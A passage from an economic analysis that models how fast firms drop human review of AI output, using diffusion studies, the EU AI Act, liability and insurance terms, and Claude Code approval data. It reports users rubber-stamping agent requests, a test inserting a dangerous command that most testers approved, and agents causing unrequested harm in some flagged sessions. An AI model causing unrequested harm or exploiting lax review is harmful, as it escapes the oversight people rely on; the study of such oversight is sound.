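| Steel bars | 0.075 to 0.18 | 1977–2002 | 24% to 81% | 0.10 | 0.6 to 1.4 |
| AT&T telephones | up to 0.36 | 1930–1940 | 32% to 60% | 0.12 | 0.3 or more (one firm's choice) |
| Bund futures | 0.03 | January–July 1998 | 50% to 95% | 5.9 | almost 200 (mostly network effects) |

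These cases do not support the claim that κ rises with the gap. The smallest gap has the highest κ, and US retail, with a gap of 0.30, had a κ of only about 0.08. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since underestimating the gap inflates κ. Economists are also more likely to study markets where a cheaper method took over than markets where one failed to spread, so all three values of κ are probably higher than in a typical market.

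How easily buyers can compare and switch seems to explain more. A Bund contract is nearly the same on either exchange, and a steel bar from a minimill reinforces concrete as well as any other. Shops differ in location, range and service, and their κ was much lower. An AI-using firm that sells something standardised, such as routine translation, may therefore face a κ closer to that of steel bars than to the average factory's. With κ = 1.4, the online service's type would fall from 90 to 10 per cent of its market in 4.6 years, compared with 16 years at the highest factory estimate. The same fall would still take 24 years for the manufacturer's type and about 130 for the insurer's.

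None of the episodes tests a lasting gap as large as 1.7 between whole firms, so the argument that gaps of that size bring faster selection depends on calculations about cash and capacity.

### Whether AI changes the response itself

Copying could speed up selection even if buyers behaved as before. Yudkowsky argued that companies copy themselves too poorly to evolve much, while Patel expects AI-run firms to copy their staff exactly. But a low-cost firm can take over a market by growing, without creating new firms like itself, so copying matters here mainly because it could help the firm grow faster.

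Rapid growth dilutes the experience of a human company's staff. If the company doubles its staff every year, half of its people at any time have been there for less than a year. But an AI company's new workers would start out knowing everything the originals knew.

Companies can also copy a single practice accurately from competitors they could never copy as a whole. About 99 minimills opened in the United States between 1963 and 1992. Over the whole period Collard-Wexler and De Loecker studied, new minimills were on average about as productive as those that closed, so newcomers did not have to rediscover the method by trial and error. Dropping reviewers is even easier to copy than the minimill method.

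Exact copying helps less than it may seem in a contest over oversight, because the firm with reviewers can copy its AI workers too, and only its reviewers remain hard to duplicate. Copying staff also doesn't remove the other delays. AT&T had one owner, standard equipment and eventually a template for each conversion, but its engineers still had to rewire every exchange and teach customers to dial. An AI insurer would need licences and enough capital to cover claims before it could double its sales, while the online service's rival might need little except computing power and customers.

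The ability to expand faster changes the forecast only where cheaper rivals would otherwise grow too slowly to meet demand. At the highest factory κ, a gap of 0.13 gives the manufacturer's cheaper rivals an extra 5 per cent of growth a year, which an ordinary company can manage by hiring. Being able to grow tenfold would make no difference to them, because too few customers want to switch. It would matter for the online service if its buyers responded as steel buyers did, because cheaper rivals with a tenth of the market would then have to more than double in size in the first year to keep up with demand.

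Anthropic's fourteenfold growth in revenue is a 2026 example of how fast an AI company can expand. A group of firms growing at that rate would go from 1 per cent to half of a market of constant size in 18 months. But Anthropic sells AI itself, at a loss, in a rapidly expanding market. Its growth shows that an AI business can add capacity and customers this quickly, but not that an insurer or translation agency without reviewers could win existing customers from rivals as quickly.

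Rapid growth in demand could reduce the share of business under oversight even without a cost gap. Suppose every firm in a market has reviewers, and cheap AI then attracts enough new customers to double total sales each year. If the original firms can find and train only enough reviewers to grow by 30 per cent a year, newcomers without reviewers will take the rest. After three years, the market is eight times its original size and the original firms have 2.2 times their original sales, so their share has fallen from 100 to 27 per cent, although none has lost a customer. No estimate of κ would predict this, because the original firms' growth is limited by the supply of reviewers and not by price.

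## Adding the firms that drop oversight by their own decision

An insurer can dismiss its reviewers long before it loses any customers. Most past productivity growth came from firms changing how they work, and only a small share from sales moving to better firms. A forecast that counts only market selection will therefore usually underestimate how fast firms drop oversight.

The abandonment rate, μ (mu), is the yearly fraction of firms with human oversight that drop it by their own decision. If μ is constant and we leave closures aside, a fraction e^(−μt) of the firms still have oversight after t years, so the half-life of the group is

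half-life = ln 2/μ

At 5 per cent a year, half the firms have dropped oversight after 13.9 years, and at 20 per cent after 3.5 years. Even at the slower rate, the share of firms that keep oversight falls from 90 to 10 per cent in 44 years. With a cost gap of 10 per cent, market selection takes more than a century to reduce those firms' market share from 90 to 10 per cent.

### Counting the firms that stop

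The direct way to estimate μ is to follow a group of firms and divide the number that drop oversight by the total years they spent with it. Suppose 100 insurers have reviewers. Over two years, 15 of them dismiss their reviewers and 5 close, which leaves 80. An average of 90 insurers had reviewers over the two years, which makes 180 firm-years, so μ is 15/180, or about 8 per cent a year. The five closures are already included in market selection, so adding them to μ would count them twice.

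A count of firms misses partial changes. An insurer that cuts its reviewers from forty to five still counts as having oversight, although people may now read only an eighth of the decisions. The share of decisions that a person reviews is a better measure, and its rate of decline can be calculated in the same way. If the share falls from 100 to 60 per cent in two years, the yearly rate is ln(100/60)/2, or 26 per cent.

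μ may also rise over time, because managers copy one another. Suppose the abandonment rate is φP, where P is the share of firms that have already dropped oversight and φ (phi) is the speed of imitation. With φ = 0.5, μ is 5 per cent when a tenth of firms have stopped, 25 per cent when half have, and 45 per cent when nine tenths have. The fall from 90 to 10 per cent then takes 4.39/φ, or 8.8 years. A forecaster who measured 5 per cent at the start and assumed it would stay there would expect 44 years.

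### How fast profitable changes spread

Economists have measured φ for many new technologies. The classic study, Zvi Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957), fitted this S-shaped curve to the spread of hybrid seed among American farmers. In Iowa, hybrids went from about 10 to 90 per cent of the corn acreage in roughly four years, which gives a φ of about 1.1. Hybrids spread more slowly in states where they raised farmers' profits less.

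Edwin Mansfield extended the idea to large companies in *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961). He studied twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railways. The time before half of the large firms used an innovation ranged from 0.9 to 15 years and averaged 7.8. If we treat these times as half-lives, they correspond to a μ of 77, 5 and 9 per cent. Most of the variation fitted a simple equation:

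φ = A + 0.53R − 0.027I

R is the payback period that firms in the industry required, divided by the innovation's actual payback period. I is the investment the innovation needed, as a percentage of the firm's assets. A is a constant for each industry, between about −0.3 and −0.6.

Dismissing reviewers requires almost no investment, so I is close to zero. Suppose severance pay equals half a year of the reviewers' wages, managers want their money back within two years, and A is −0.5. The result then depends on what share of their wages the reviewers earn back for the firm by preventing losses or attracting customers.

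| Share of wages that reviewers earn back | Payback period of dismissing them (years) | φ | Years from 90% to 10% of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.62 | 2.7 |
| Half | 1 | 0.56 | 7.8 |
| Three quarters | 2 | 0.03 | 146 |

This calculation does not include the oversight cost gap. Reviewers add 2 per cent to the insurer's costs and nearly double the online service's, but if they bring neither firm any financial benefit, both firms recover the severance pay six months after dismissing them. The insurer could therefore drop oversight within a few years, even though competitors would need centuries to take its customers. Managers probably give less attention to a 2 per cent saving than to a larger one, but Mansfield's equation does not account for this.

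The equation is based on firms buying machines and adopting processes, and firms could be faster or slower to stop a practice than to adopt one. A firm needs no new equipment to stop reviewing, but it does need some confidence that the AI will not cause a disaster. If other departments rely on the reviewers' work, the firm also has to reorganise those departments, as AT&T had to when it replaced its operators.

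There can also be a delay before diffusion starts. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. A delay that long seems unlikely here, because the firms in question already use AI and some have already stopped checking parts of its work.

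### What managers say and what users do

Managers say they want to keep human review. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (Rost and Stephany, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 1,435 German firms, run mainly between June and August 2026. Managers imagined a lasting need for extra capacity. Half read that the tasks were standardised, such as data maintenance, and half that they required judgement, such as preparing individual recommendations. On average, managers rated the importance of having a person critically review the AI's results at 4.32 out of 5 for standardised tasks and about 0.15 points higher for those requiring judgement.

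Firms that already used more kinds of AI rated review slightly higher, by 0.06 points for each additional kind. This is some evidence against firms losing interest in checking as they get used to AI. But the firms were not assigned their AI at random, and those that check carefully may feel safer adopting more.

The managers could give these answers without committing any money. Rost and Stephany did not ask how many salaries review was worth, or whether a manager would keep paying them after a competitor had stopped. A single survey also can't give a value for μ, because that requires data from two dates. But the research institute ZEW runs this survey every quarter and could ask the same firms each year what share of AI output a person reads. If 50 out of 1,000 firms stopped reviewing within a year, then allowing for sampling error, μ would be between about 3.6 and 6.4 per cent a year,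 and the half-life between about 11 and 19 years.

Data on behaviour suggest much faster change, at least in software. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing and running programs, originally asked the user to approve each risky step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and this share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Nearly all of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

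About 1 per cent of all users were adding such a rule each week, out of the 50.5 per cent who didn't yet have one. This gives an abandonment rate of 2 per cent of the remaining group per week, or a μ of about 1 per year, with a half-life of eight months.

This rate covers only one kind of oversight, the approval of single steps, and it would be a mistake to apply it to insurers. The figures describe users, not firms, and part of the growth may come from changes in who uses the product. A programmer who lets the agent run commands freely may still read the finished code before anyone uses it. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they seem to save their attention for larger decisions. Anthropic also published the figures to justify a change to its own product.

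Earlier research by Anthropic found a similar shift. According to the technology news site The Decoder, new users let the agent run a whole session without step-by-step approval about 20 per cent of the time, and experienced users did so more often. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* notes that experienced users also interrupted the agent more. Someone who watches the agent and can stop it is still overseeing it, so anyone who counted only approvals would wrongly conclude that these users had abandoned oversight. The Decoder also reports that agents are still rare outside software development.

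Suppliers can also change many firms' practices at once. On 24 March 2026, Anthropic introduced a preview of "auto mode", in which an automated check replaces most of the user's approvals (*Auto mode for Claude Code*, 2026). By 14 August, less than five months later, it was the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, though large companies on the Enterprise plan still had to choose it. A μ estimated from firms copying one another would miss a change like this.

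For the review of important decisions in ordinary firms, Mansfield's average of 9 per cent is a more sensible starting point than the rate from Claude Code. The true figure could easily be half or twice that.

### The layoff trap and how oversight differs

Firms may drop oversight even if all of them would prefer a world in which nobody did. *The AI Layoff Trap* analyses a problem of this kind. Several identical firms each choose what share of their workers to replace with AI. Replaced workers who don't find equally well-paid jobs spend less, and some of that spending would have gone to these same firms. With N firms in the market, each bears only 1/N of the sales that its own layoffs destroy, so

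gain from replacing a worker = wage saving − lost spending/N

Suppose there are ten firms, and replacing a worker saves a firm 30 but cuts spending in the market by 40, a loss the ten firms share equally. A firm that replaces a worker gains 30 − 4 = 26, whatever the others do. If all ten replace one worker each, every firm saves 30 and loses 40, so each ends up 10 worse off than if none had done it. In the full model, each further task is harder to automate, so firms may stop before automating everything, but they still automate more than the amount that would maximise their joint profits.

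An agreement to hold back on automation would not last. Each member gains by breaking it, firms can't see how much their rivals automate, and a firm that has automated can't easily go back. If six of the ten firms did cooperate, they would take account of only six tenths of the lost spending, and the other four would benefit from the six firms' restraint.

When an insurer dismisses its reviewers, the harm falls mainly on third parties, such as customers whose valid claims the AI refuses, or members of the public if an AI system does something dangerous. Rival insurers lose nothing. This makes the problem harder to solve in one respect than in the layoff model, where a monopolist holds back because it bears the whole loss of sales. A monopoly insurer has no such reason to keep its reviewers, and may have less reason than a small one, because dissatisfied customers have nowhere else to go.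 Insurers would also gain little from a pact to keep reviewers, since most of the benefit would go to claimants.

The layoff model fits oversight better when customers blame a whole industry for one firm's mistake. If a scandal at one of ten insurers drives customers away from all of them equally, the insurer that caused it bears a tenth of the loss. The formula above then applies, with the reviewers' wages as the saving and the expected loss from a scandal in place of the lost spending.

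Some of the model's policy lessons also apply to oversight. A tax on profits does not change a firm's decision to automate, because it takes the same fraction of the profit either way. A charge on each automated task does change the decision. In the example, a charge of 36, equal to the loss imposed on the other nine firms, turns the gain of 26 into a loss of 10. The equivalent for oversight would be a charge on each unreviewed decision equal to the expected harm to outsiders.

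*The AI Layoff Trap* also cites a 2025 working paper by Bastani and Cachon, which finds that as AI gets more reliable, it becomes prohibitively expensive to motivate people to oversee it effectively. This is probably because careful and careless reviewers both report no errors nearly every day, so the employer can't tell whom to reward. If so, μ will tend to rise as AI improves, because firms will pay more for reviews and trust them less.

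### Duties that bind all competitors or only some

A law that makes every competitor keep the same oversight removes the cost gap among them, but a law that binds only some of them widens it. Suppose people check a quarter of the online service's work, which gives it a cost gap of 0.22 against foreign rivals that check nothing. Its government then requires domestic firms to check everything. If they all obey, their μ falls to zero, but the gap rises to 0.68. At the highest factory estimate of κ, market selection would cut their market share from 90 to 10 per cent in 16 years instead of 50.

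The best-known duty of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. The Act also requires firms that use such systems to assign oversight to competent staff.

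The duty covers only some uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists examples such as scoring exams, sorting job applications, assessing credit and operating critical infrastructure. Translation and routine customer support, where the oversight cost gap could become largest, are not among them. For insurers, the Act covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices in life and health insurance. It doesn't list handling private insurance claims, so the insurer with forty reviewers may have no duty to keep any of them.

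The duty also doesn't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the rules take effect on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The regulation that changed these dates came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The change postponed the first date by 16 months but left the oversight duty as it was (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, and only one had appeared by October 2026.

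At a μ of 20 per cent, 23 per cent of firms with oversight would drop it during a 16-month delay, compared with 6 per cent at a μ of 5 per cent. Firms have some reason to keep reviewers they would otherwise need to hire again, but this depends on whether they believe the duty will take effect on the new date. European banks welcomed the postponement (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments merely bought time. If her view spreads, further changes are likely.

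Complying with the EU AI Act may cost much less than the oversight in the earlier examples. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission estimates the extra cost for certain high-risk systems at €23,850 to €40,400 per system. This covers all the Act's requirements, not only oversight. Even the higher estimate is less than the pay of one reviewer at €50,000 a year, and forty such reviewers would cost €2 million a year.

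The estimate is plausible only because Article 14 does not generally require a person to read every decision. The exception is AI that identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two people must confirm each match. A firm could probably dismiss most of its reviewers, keep a few trained people who can stop the system, and still comply. If this minimum cost a twentieth of full review, the online service's gap against a rival with no oversight would be only 0.05. A duty this light would hardly expose firms to foreign competition, but no one would read most decisions.

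### Enforcement and foreign rivals

A duty lowers μ only as far as firms expect someone to enforce it. If the threat of inspection deters three quarters of the firms that would otherwise drop oversight each year, μ falls from 20 to 5 per cent, and the half-life rises from 3.5 to 13.9 years.

For large firms, fines for breaching the high-risk duties can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A firm that saves €2 million a year by ignoring a duty and risks a fine of €15 million gains on average if the yearly chance of a fine is below 13 per cent. Few regulators inspect that often, although a firm may also fear the publicity. The 2026 amendments give the EU's AI Office a larger part in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Inspectors can check fairly easily whether a firm employs reviewers, but not whether the reviewers pay attention.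 Under a strict law, the measured μ could therefore be close to zero even if reviewers approved nearly everything without reading it.

Cooley points out that the AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market, so a foreign lender that uses AI to assess European borrowers has the same duty as a European one. Foreign rivals can still avoid the duty when they compete with European firms for customers outside the EU, or when they are hard to inspect. *The AI Layoff Trap* raises the same concern about the automation tax it proposes. A tax in one country could push AI use abroad, so countries might have to coordinate or charge for AI use at the border, as some do for carbon emissions.

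Competition from abroad can also weaken the law. Raposo recounts that supporters of the 2026 amendments spoke of protecting Europe's competitiveness. If cheaper foreign rivals lead a government to postpone or narrow a duty, μ rises at home before those rivals have taken much business.

### Liability, insurance and voluntary commitments

Liability raises the firm's own cost of errors and doesn't require anyone to inspect its reviewers. In the earlier example, the online service spent 9.5 per unit on reviewers, its AI made a serious error in 2 per cent of jobs, and reviewers caught three quarters of them. Reviewers save the firm money if each error would cost it more than 9.5/(0.02 × 0.75), or about 633. Each error originally cost the firm only 300, so it was cheaper to drop the reviewers. If a court made the firm pay another 400 per error to the people harmed, the total would be 700 and keeping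 the reviewers would be cheaper. If a better AI made a tenth as many errors, the threshold would rise to about 6,300.

This incentive fails if victims don't know that an AI harmed them, can't prove it, or win more than the firm can pay. A disaster that bankrupts the firm costs its owners no more than their investment, however many people it harms. Liability is therefore better suited to frequent, visible mistakes than to rare catastrophes.

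Insurance against such claims can preserve or remove the incentive to keep reviewers. If the online service pays the same premium with or without reviewers, and the policy covers every error, dismissing the reviewers costs it nothing in claims, and its net cost gap rises from 0.41 back to 0.68. If having reviewers lowers the premium by the 4.5 per unit they save in claims, the gap stays at 0.41. The insurer would then want evidence that the reviews work, and it could refuse to pay if the firm had secretly stopped them.

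Voluntary commitments are weaker because a company can withdraw from them. Suppose the leading AI developers in one country promised to keep people in charge of important decisions and to hire outside auditors. Their promise would not bind foreign developers or the insurers, manufacturers and online services that use their AI.

The auditors could still help the developers that signed. Agreements between rivals can fail because no firm can see whether the others are keeping their word. If auditors reported publicly whether each company has people who review important AI decisions and can stop them, a company could keep its own reviewers without guessing whether its rivals had already dismissed theirs.

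## Putting the forecast together and judging it

The selection response κ, the oversight cost gap g and the abandonment rate μ can all go into one equation for how fast a market loses human oversight.

### The combined equation

Let p be the share of a market's output that comes from firms with human oversight, and let s now stand for κg. Then

dp/dt = −p[s(1 − p) + μ]

For the online service, whose gap is 0.68, the lowest factory estimate of κ (0.075) gives s = 0.051. If μ is 5 per cent and 90 per cent of output is under oversight, that share falls by 0.9 × (0.1 × 0.051 + 0.05), or about 5 percentage points a year. Dismissals cause nine tenths of the fall, because there are few cheaper rivals to lose customers to. Once the share has fallen to 50 per cent, selection causes about a third of the fall.

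The equation is easier to solve for q = 1/p. Writing r for s + μ gives dq/dt = rq − s, and the solution is

1/p = s/r + (1/p₀ − s/r)e^(rt)

where p₀ is the share at the start. To find how long a fall from 90 to 10 per cent takes, set p₀ = 0.9 and 1/p = 10:

t = ln[(10 − s/r)/(1.11 − s/r)]/r

In the example, r is 0.101 and s/r is 0.505, so t = ln(15.7)/0.101, or 27 years. With μ = 0 the formula reduces to the earlier 4.39/(κg).

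The equation assumes that firms that dismiss their reviewers are of average size and keep their customers. It also assumes that no firm brings reviewers back, although some might after a scandal or when a new law takes effect.

### Three industries

The table gives the number of years it takes to fall from 90 to 10 per cent for the online service and the manufacturer. Both values of μ are assumed. Mansfield's average for new industrial technologies, 9 per cent, lies between them, but nobody has measured how fast firms stop reviewing AI.

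| Firm | κ | Selection alone | With μ = 5% (assumed) | With μ = 20% (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online service, g = 0.68 | 0.075 | 86 | 27 | 9 |
| | 0.40 | 16 | 11 | 6 |
| Manufacturer, g = 0.13 | 0.075 | 451 | 39 | 11 |
| | 0.40 | 85 | 27 | 9 |

Selection alone would take about five times as long at the manufacturer as at the online service, but with a μ of 20 per cent, the two industries are at most three years apart. Over the next few decades, competition from cheaper firms hardly matters to firms like the manufacturer, and whether they keep their reviewers depends mainly on what managers decide.

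A legal duty can hold μ close to zero. Many US health insurers must by law have a medical professional review every refusal (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*). Suppose one of them has a cost gap of 0.024 against rivals that escape the duty, the same gap as the insurer with forty reviewers. If no firm ever breaks the law, selection alone takes about 460 to 2,400 years. If 1 per cent of firms a year find a way to stop the reviews (also an assumption), the range is about 140 to 200 years. If the duty binds every competitor, there is no cost gap, and at the same 1 per cent rate it takes 220 years.

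These very long times describe how long insurers would keep employing reviewers, but the reviews could lose their effect much sooner. Mello and colleagues report growing concern that medical reviewers are not thorough enough. An AI summary of a patient's file may suggest the "right" answer before the reviewer has looked at the evidence, and some critics worry that insurers press reviewers to follow the AI's recommendation. If a tenth of the remaining effective reviews became formalities each year (an invented rate), effective oversight would fall from 90 to 10 per cent in 20 years instead of 220.

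### When AI keeps getting cheaper

So far g has stayed fixed, but it rises as AI gets cheaper if reviewers cost as much as before. If the online service's AI costs halve every year, its g rises from 0.68 to 0.83 after one year, 0.93 after two and 1.05 after five, close to its ceiling of 1.06. The solution above is then no longer exact, so the forecaster has to calculate the share in small time steps, updating g at each one.

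| Online service | Years with g fixed at 0.68 | Years with AI costs halving yearly |
|---|---|---|
| κ = 0.075, selection alone | 86 | 56 |
| κ = 0.40, selection alone | 16 | 11 |
| κ = 0.075, μ = 5% (assumed) | 27 | 23 |
| κ = 0.40, μ = 20% (assumed) | 6 | 5 |

Even if AI were free, the manufacturer's gap would rise only to 0.14. With the lower κ and a μ of 5 per cent, this increase would shorten the forecast time by less than a year.

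Wider use of AI would have a larger effect on the manufacturer than cheaper AI. If AI could replace 80 per cent of the manufacturer's original costs instead of 60, the manufacturer's gap would be 0.29. With μ at 5 per cent, the forecast would fall from 39 to 35 years at the lower κ and from 27 to 19 at the higher one. A forecaster who expects robots to take over manual work should therefore spend more effort on estimating when that will happen than on the price of AI models.

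### Which inputs matter most

We can compare the inputs by varying one at a time from a middle case. The middle case uses a κ of 0.17, about the geometric mean of the two factory estimates, and Mansfield's 9 per cent for μ. It gives 14 years for the online service and 21 for the manufacturer. The lower value of g assumes people check a quarter of the work, and the upper value uses the review costs from GDPval, OpenAI's study of office tasks.

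| Input | Range | Online service (years) | Manufacturer (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | 5% to 20% | 19 to 8 | 35 to 10 |
| g | 0.22 to 1.68 (online), 0.03 to 0.30 (manufacturer) | 19 to 9 | 23 to 18 |
| κ | 0.075 to 0.40 | 18 to 9 | 23 to 18 |

At the manufacturer, μ accounts for about 70 per cent of the three spreads added together, with g second and κ a close third. At the online service, μ and g each account for about 35 per cent and κ for 30. The ranking depends on the ranges used, and the range for μ is the least well supported. If firms behaved like the Claude Code users who wrote standing approval rules, μ would be about 1, and the online service's type would fall to 10 per cent in about two years at either factory value of κ. That rate can't serve as an estimate for firms, but it shows how little is known about the upper limit of μ.

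A constant μ also hides the effect of imitation. Suppose 2 per cent of firms stop each year without looking at anyone else, and the rest copy rivals that have already stopped, with the speed of imitation φ at 0.5 (both numbers are assumed). If the share of firms that have stopped is roughly 1 − p, then μ is 0.02 + φ(1 − p), and the equation becomes

dp/dt = −p[(s + φ)(1 − p) + 0.02]

Imitation now has the same form as selection. For the manufacturer at the lower κ, the fall takes 8 years, compared with 29 if μ stayed at its initial 7 per cent. Because φ and s appear only as a sum, estimating them separately requires records of which firms changed their policy and which lost customers, not just a record of p over time.

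The starting share matters less once dismissals are included than under selection alone. In the online service's middle case, starting from 99 per cent instead of 90 adds about 21 years if only selection operates, but one year if μ is 9 per cent, because dismissals quickly create the first cheaper rivals.

### Why agreement with the five-year forecast would be an accident

The naive forecast, taken directly from profit persistence, was that nine tenths of oversight would disappear in about five years. With λ at 0.62, the fall from 90 to 10 per cent takes 4.6 years. The shortest time in the combined forecast for the online service is 5 or 6 years, which appears to support the naive method.

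A forecaster could make the two forecasts match exactly by setting κ to 0.40 and μ to 31 per cent, but they would differ again if conditions changed. If the online service's reviewers became twice as expensive, its gap would rise to 1.08 and the combined forecast would fall to 3.9 years. The naive forecast would still be 4.6 years, because a half-life doesn't depend on the size of the gap. If profits faded faster for some other reason, and λ fell to 0.4, the naive forecast would drop to 2.4 years and the combined one would not change.

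### Mistakes a reviewer should look for

Someone who checks a forecast of this kind can find most of the serious errors by looking at where each number came from.

- The forecast uses λ as κ. Both numbers usually lie between 0 and 1 and both come from yearly company data, so the swap is easy to miss. A κ of 0.62 would give the online service 10 years under selection alone instead of 16 to 86. Using 1 − λ, or 0.38, is even harder to spot, because it happens to be close to the highest factory estimate. A good test is to ask what the forecaster would do if profits became more persistent. If κ would change automatically, the forecast contains this mistake.
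- The cost gap compares AI with an all-human firm. For the online service, that gap is 2.33 instead of 0.68, which cuts the time at κ = 0.40 from 16 years to less than 5.
- The data include only survivors. In the earlier example where 20 of 100 costly firms closed, a κ calculated from the survivors would be less than a fifth of the true one.
- The forecast applies κ to gaps far outside its sample. The estimate of 1.4 for steel bars comes from a cost gap of about 0.075. With a gap of 1.68, κg is 2.35, and the cheaper firms' sales would have to grow about tenfold each year relative to the others. Calculating e^(κg) takes a few seconds and exposes growth rates that no firm could reach.
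- The forecast counts reviewers who no longer check anything, which is hard to detect from outside a firm.

An experiment by Anthropic suggests how large the last error can be. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced one ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Someone counting approvals would have recorded full human oversight throughout, but only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after fifty or more requests.

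The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have been less careful than programmers at work. Anthropic also used the result to support replacing most approvals with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect if people stop paying attention to requests that are nearly always harmless.

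Weak reviews also make reviewers less likely to keep their jobs. If the online service's reviewers caught 13.6 per cent of serious errors instead of three quarters, its net gap would rise from 0.41 to 0.64. At κ = 0.40, selection alone would take 17 years instead of 27.

Under the forecast, a firm that replaced inattentive reviewers with the automated check would count as having dropped human oversight, even though its AI might do less damage. Among Claude Code sessions that a safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. The equation for p predicts how much business is overseen by people, so a legislator who cares mainly about accidents needs separate evidence on how well each kind of check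 works.

### Signs that would change the forecast

The most direct evidence would be the growth of firms with reviewers compared with similar firms without them. While neither group changes its policy, their yearly growth should differ by κg. Growth is very noisy, with a standard deviation of 20 to 40 points in Dosi and colleagues' countries. Taking 30 points, the sample has to be large enough for the expected difference to be twice its standard error:

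| Firm | Expected growth difference at κ = 0.075 | Firms of each type needed for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Online service | 5.1 points | about 280 |
| Manufacturer | 1.0 point | about 7,600 |

At κ = 0.40, ten online services of each type would be enough. A study is therefore feasible now for online services, but not for most manufacturers. It should run for at least three years, because Dosi and colleagues' results suggest that firms with higher costs may lose customers only when the cost gap opens. If the difference in growth disappeared after the first year, the forecast would have to show oversight being competed away much more slowly in the long run. No public dataset records which firms review their AI's output, so nobody can do this calculation yet.

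Tracking exits also requires knowing which firms had human reviewers, and business registers don't record this for firms that closed. Even if they did, a low number of early closures would be weak reassurance, because most closures should come late, once cheaper firms can serve most of the market.

Reviewer hours per AI task would show partial cuts in oversight. The nearest data come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Among its staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December. At that pace, interventions would halve in less than six months. But Claude's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so people may have intervened less because less went wrong.

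The same study shows why the choice of measure matters. Users with 750 sessions let Claude work without step-by-step approval in more than 40 per cent of sessions, about twice the rate for new users, but they also interrupted it more often, in 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Among Anthropic's business customers, 73 per cent of agents' actions appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share was 87 per cent for the simplest tasks and 67 per cent for complex ones, which suggests that oversight declines as firms hand over harder work. Anthropic relied on Claude to classify the actions and could not see reviews that happened later in a customer's own systems, so the true shares could be higher.

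Hours alone would not reveal careless review, so a firm, an auditor or a regulator could use the method of the dangerous-command experiment, inserting known errors into a reviewer's ordinary work and measuring the share caught. If hours fell while that share held steady, review would have become cheaper, which lowers g. If the share fell too, firms would be dropping oversight without dismissing anyone.

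Output per worker gives a hint of what manual approval costs. Anthropic reports that, among business customers that adopted the automated check, those who used it submitted about 25 per cent more code changes. If the check caused all of that increase, a firm that insisted on manual approval would pay 25 per cent more in labour for each change, a log gap of 0.22 on that part of its costs. The most productive programmers may have been the first to switch, so 0.22 is more likely too high than too low.

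Insurers' terms are currently the best public sign, because insurers have money at stake and some of their documents can be inspected. *Insuring the AI age* (Lior and Madhok, 2025) reports that underwriters generally favour having a person involved in critical AI decisions and may make human review a binding condition, so a firm that stops reviewing could lose its cover. Some will insure fully autonomous AI, but often with lower limits or strict conditions. According to a Lloyd's insurance market report summarised by Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan, underwriters have begun to ask for evidence of human review and expect it to affect premiums increasingly. At a Lloyd's forum on policy wording, the lawyer Jonathan Hopkins suggested asking every applicant who would check the AI's output and what qualifications they had (*AI and Policy Wordings*, 2026).

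A discount for human review directly reduces the cost gap. A discount worth 1 per unit would halve the gap of the insurer with forty reviewers, from 0.024 to 0.012, but would reduce the online service's only from 0.68 to 0.63. A forecaster should raise μ if insurers start to cover unsupervised AI at the same limits and prices as supervised AI. Lior and Madhok think the preference for human involvement may weaken if AI proves very reliable. They also repeat the criticism that the person in the loop is a "liability sponge", who absorbs blame but can do little to prevent harm. Even a large discount would therefore not prove that reviews prevent harm.

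Many insurers are moving towards refusing to cover AI risks. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Insurance Business) reports that between January 2025 and January 2026, professional liability insurers went from not mentioning AI to either covering it explicitly or excluding it absolutely. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) quotes a lawyer who sees more and more insurers asking US state regulators for permission to use standard exclusions for generative AI.

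The effect of exclusions on oversight is harder to predict. The sample clause Hopkins presented excludes claims from any use of AI, whether or not a person checked it, so it does not directly reward review. But a firm without cover pays for its own errors, which makes reviewers more valuable as long as the firm has enough money to pay. Conditions and discounts that depend on review are therefore clearer evidence than the number of exclusions. Large companies often bear such risks themselves, so insurers' terms mostly show what is happening at smaller ones.

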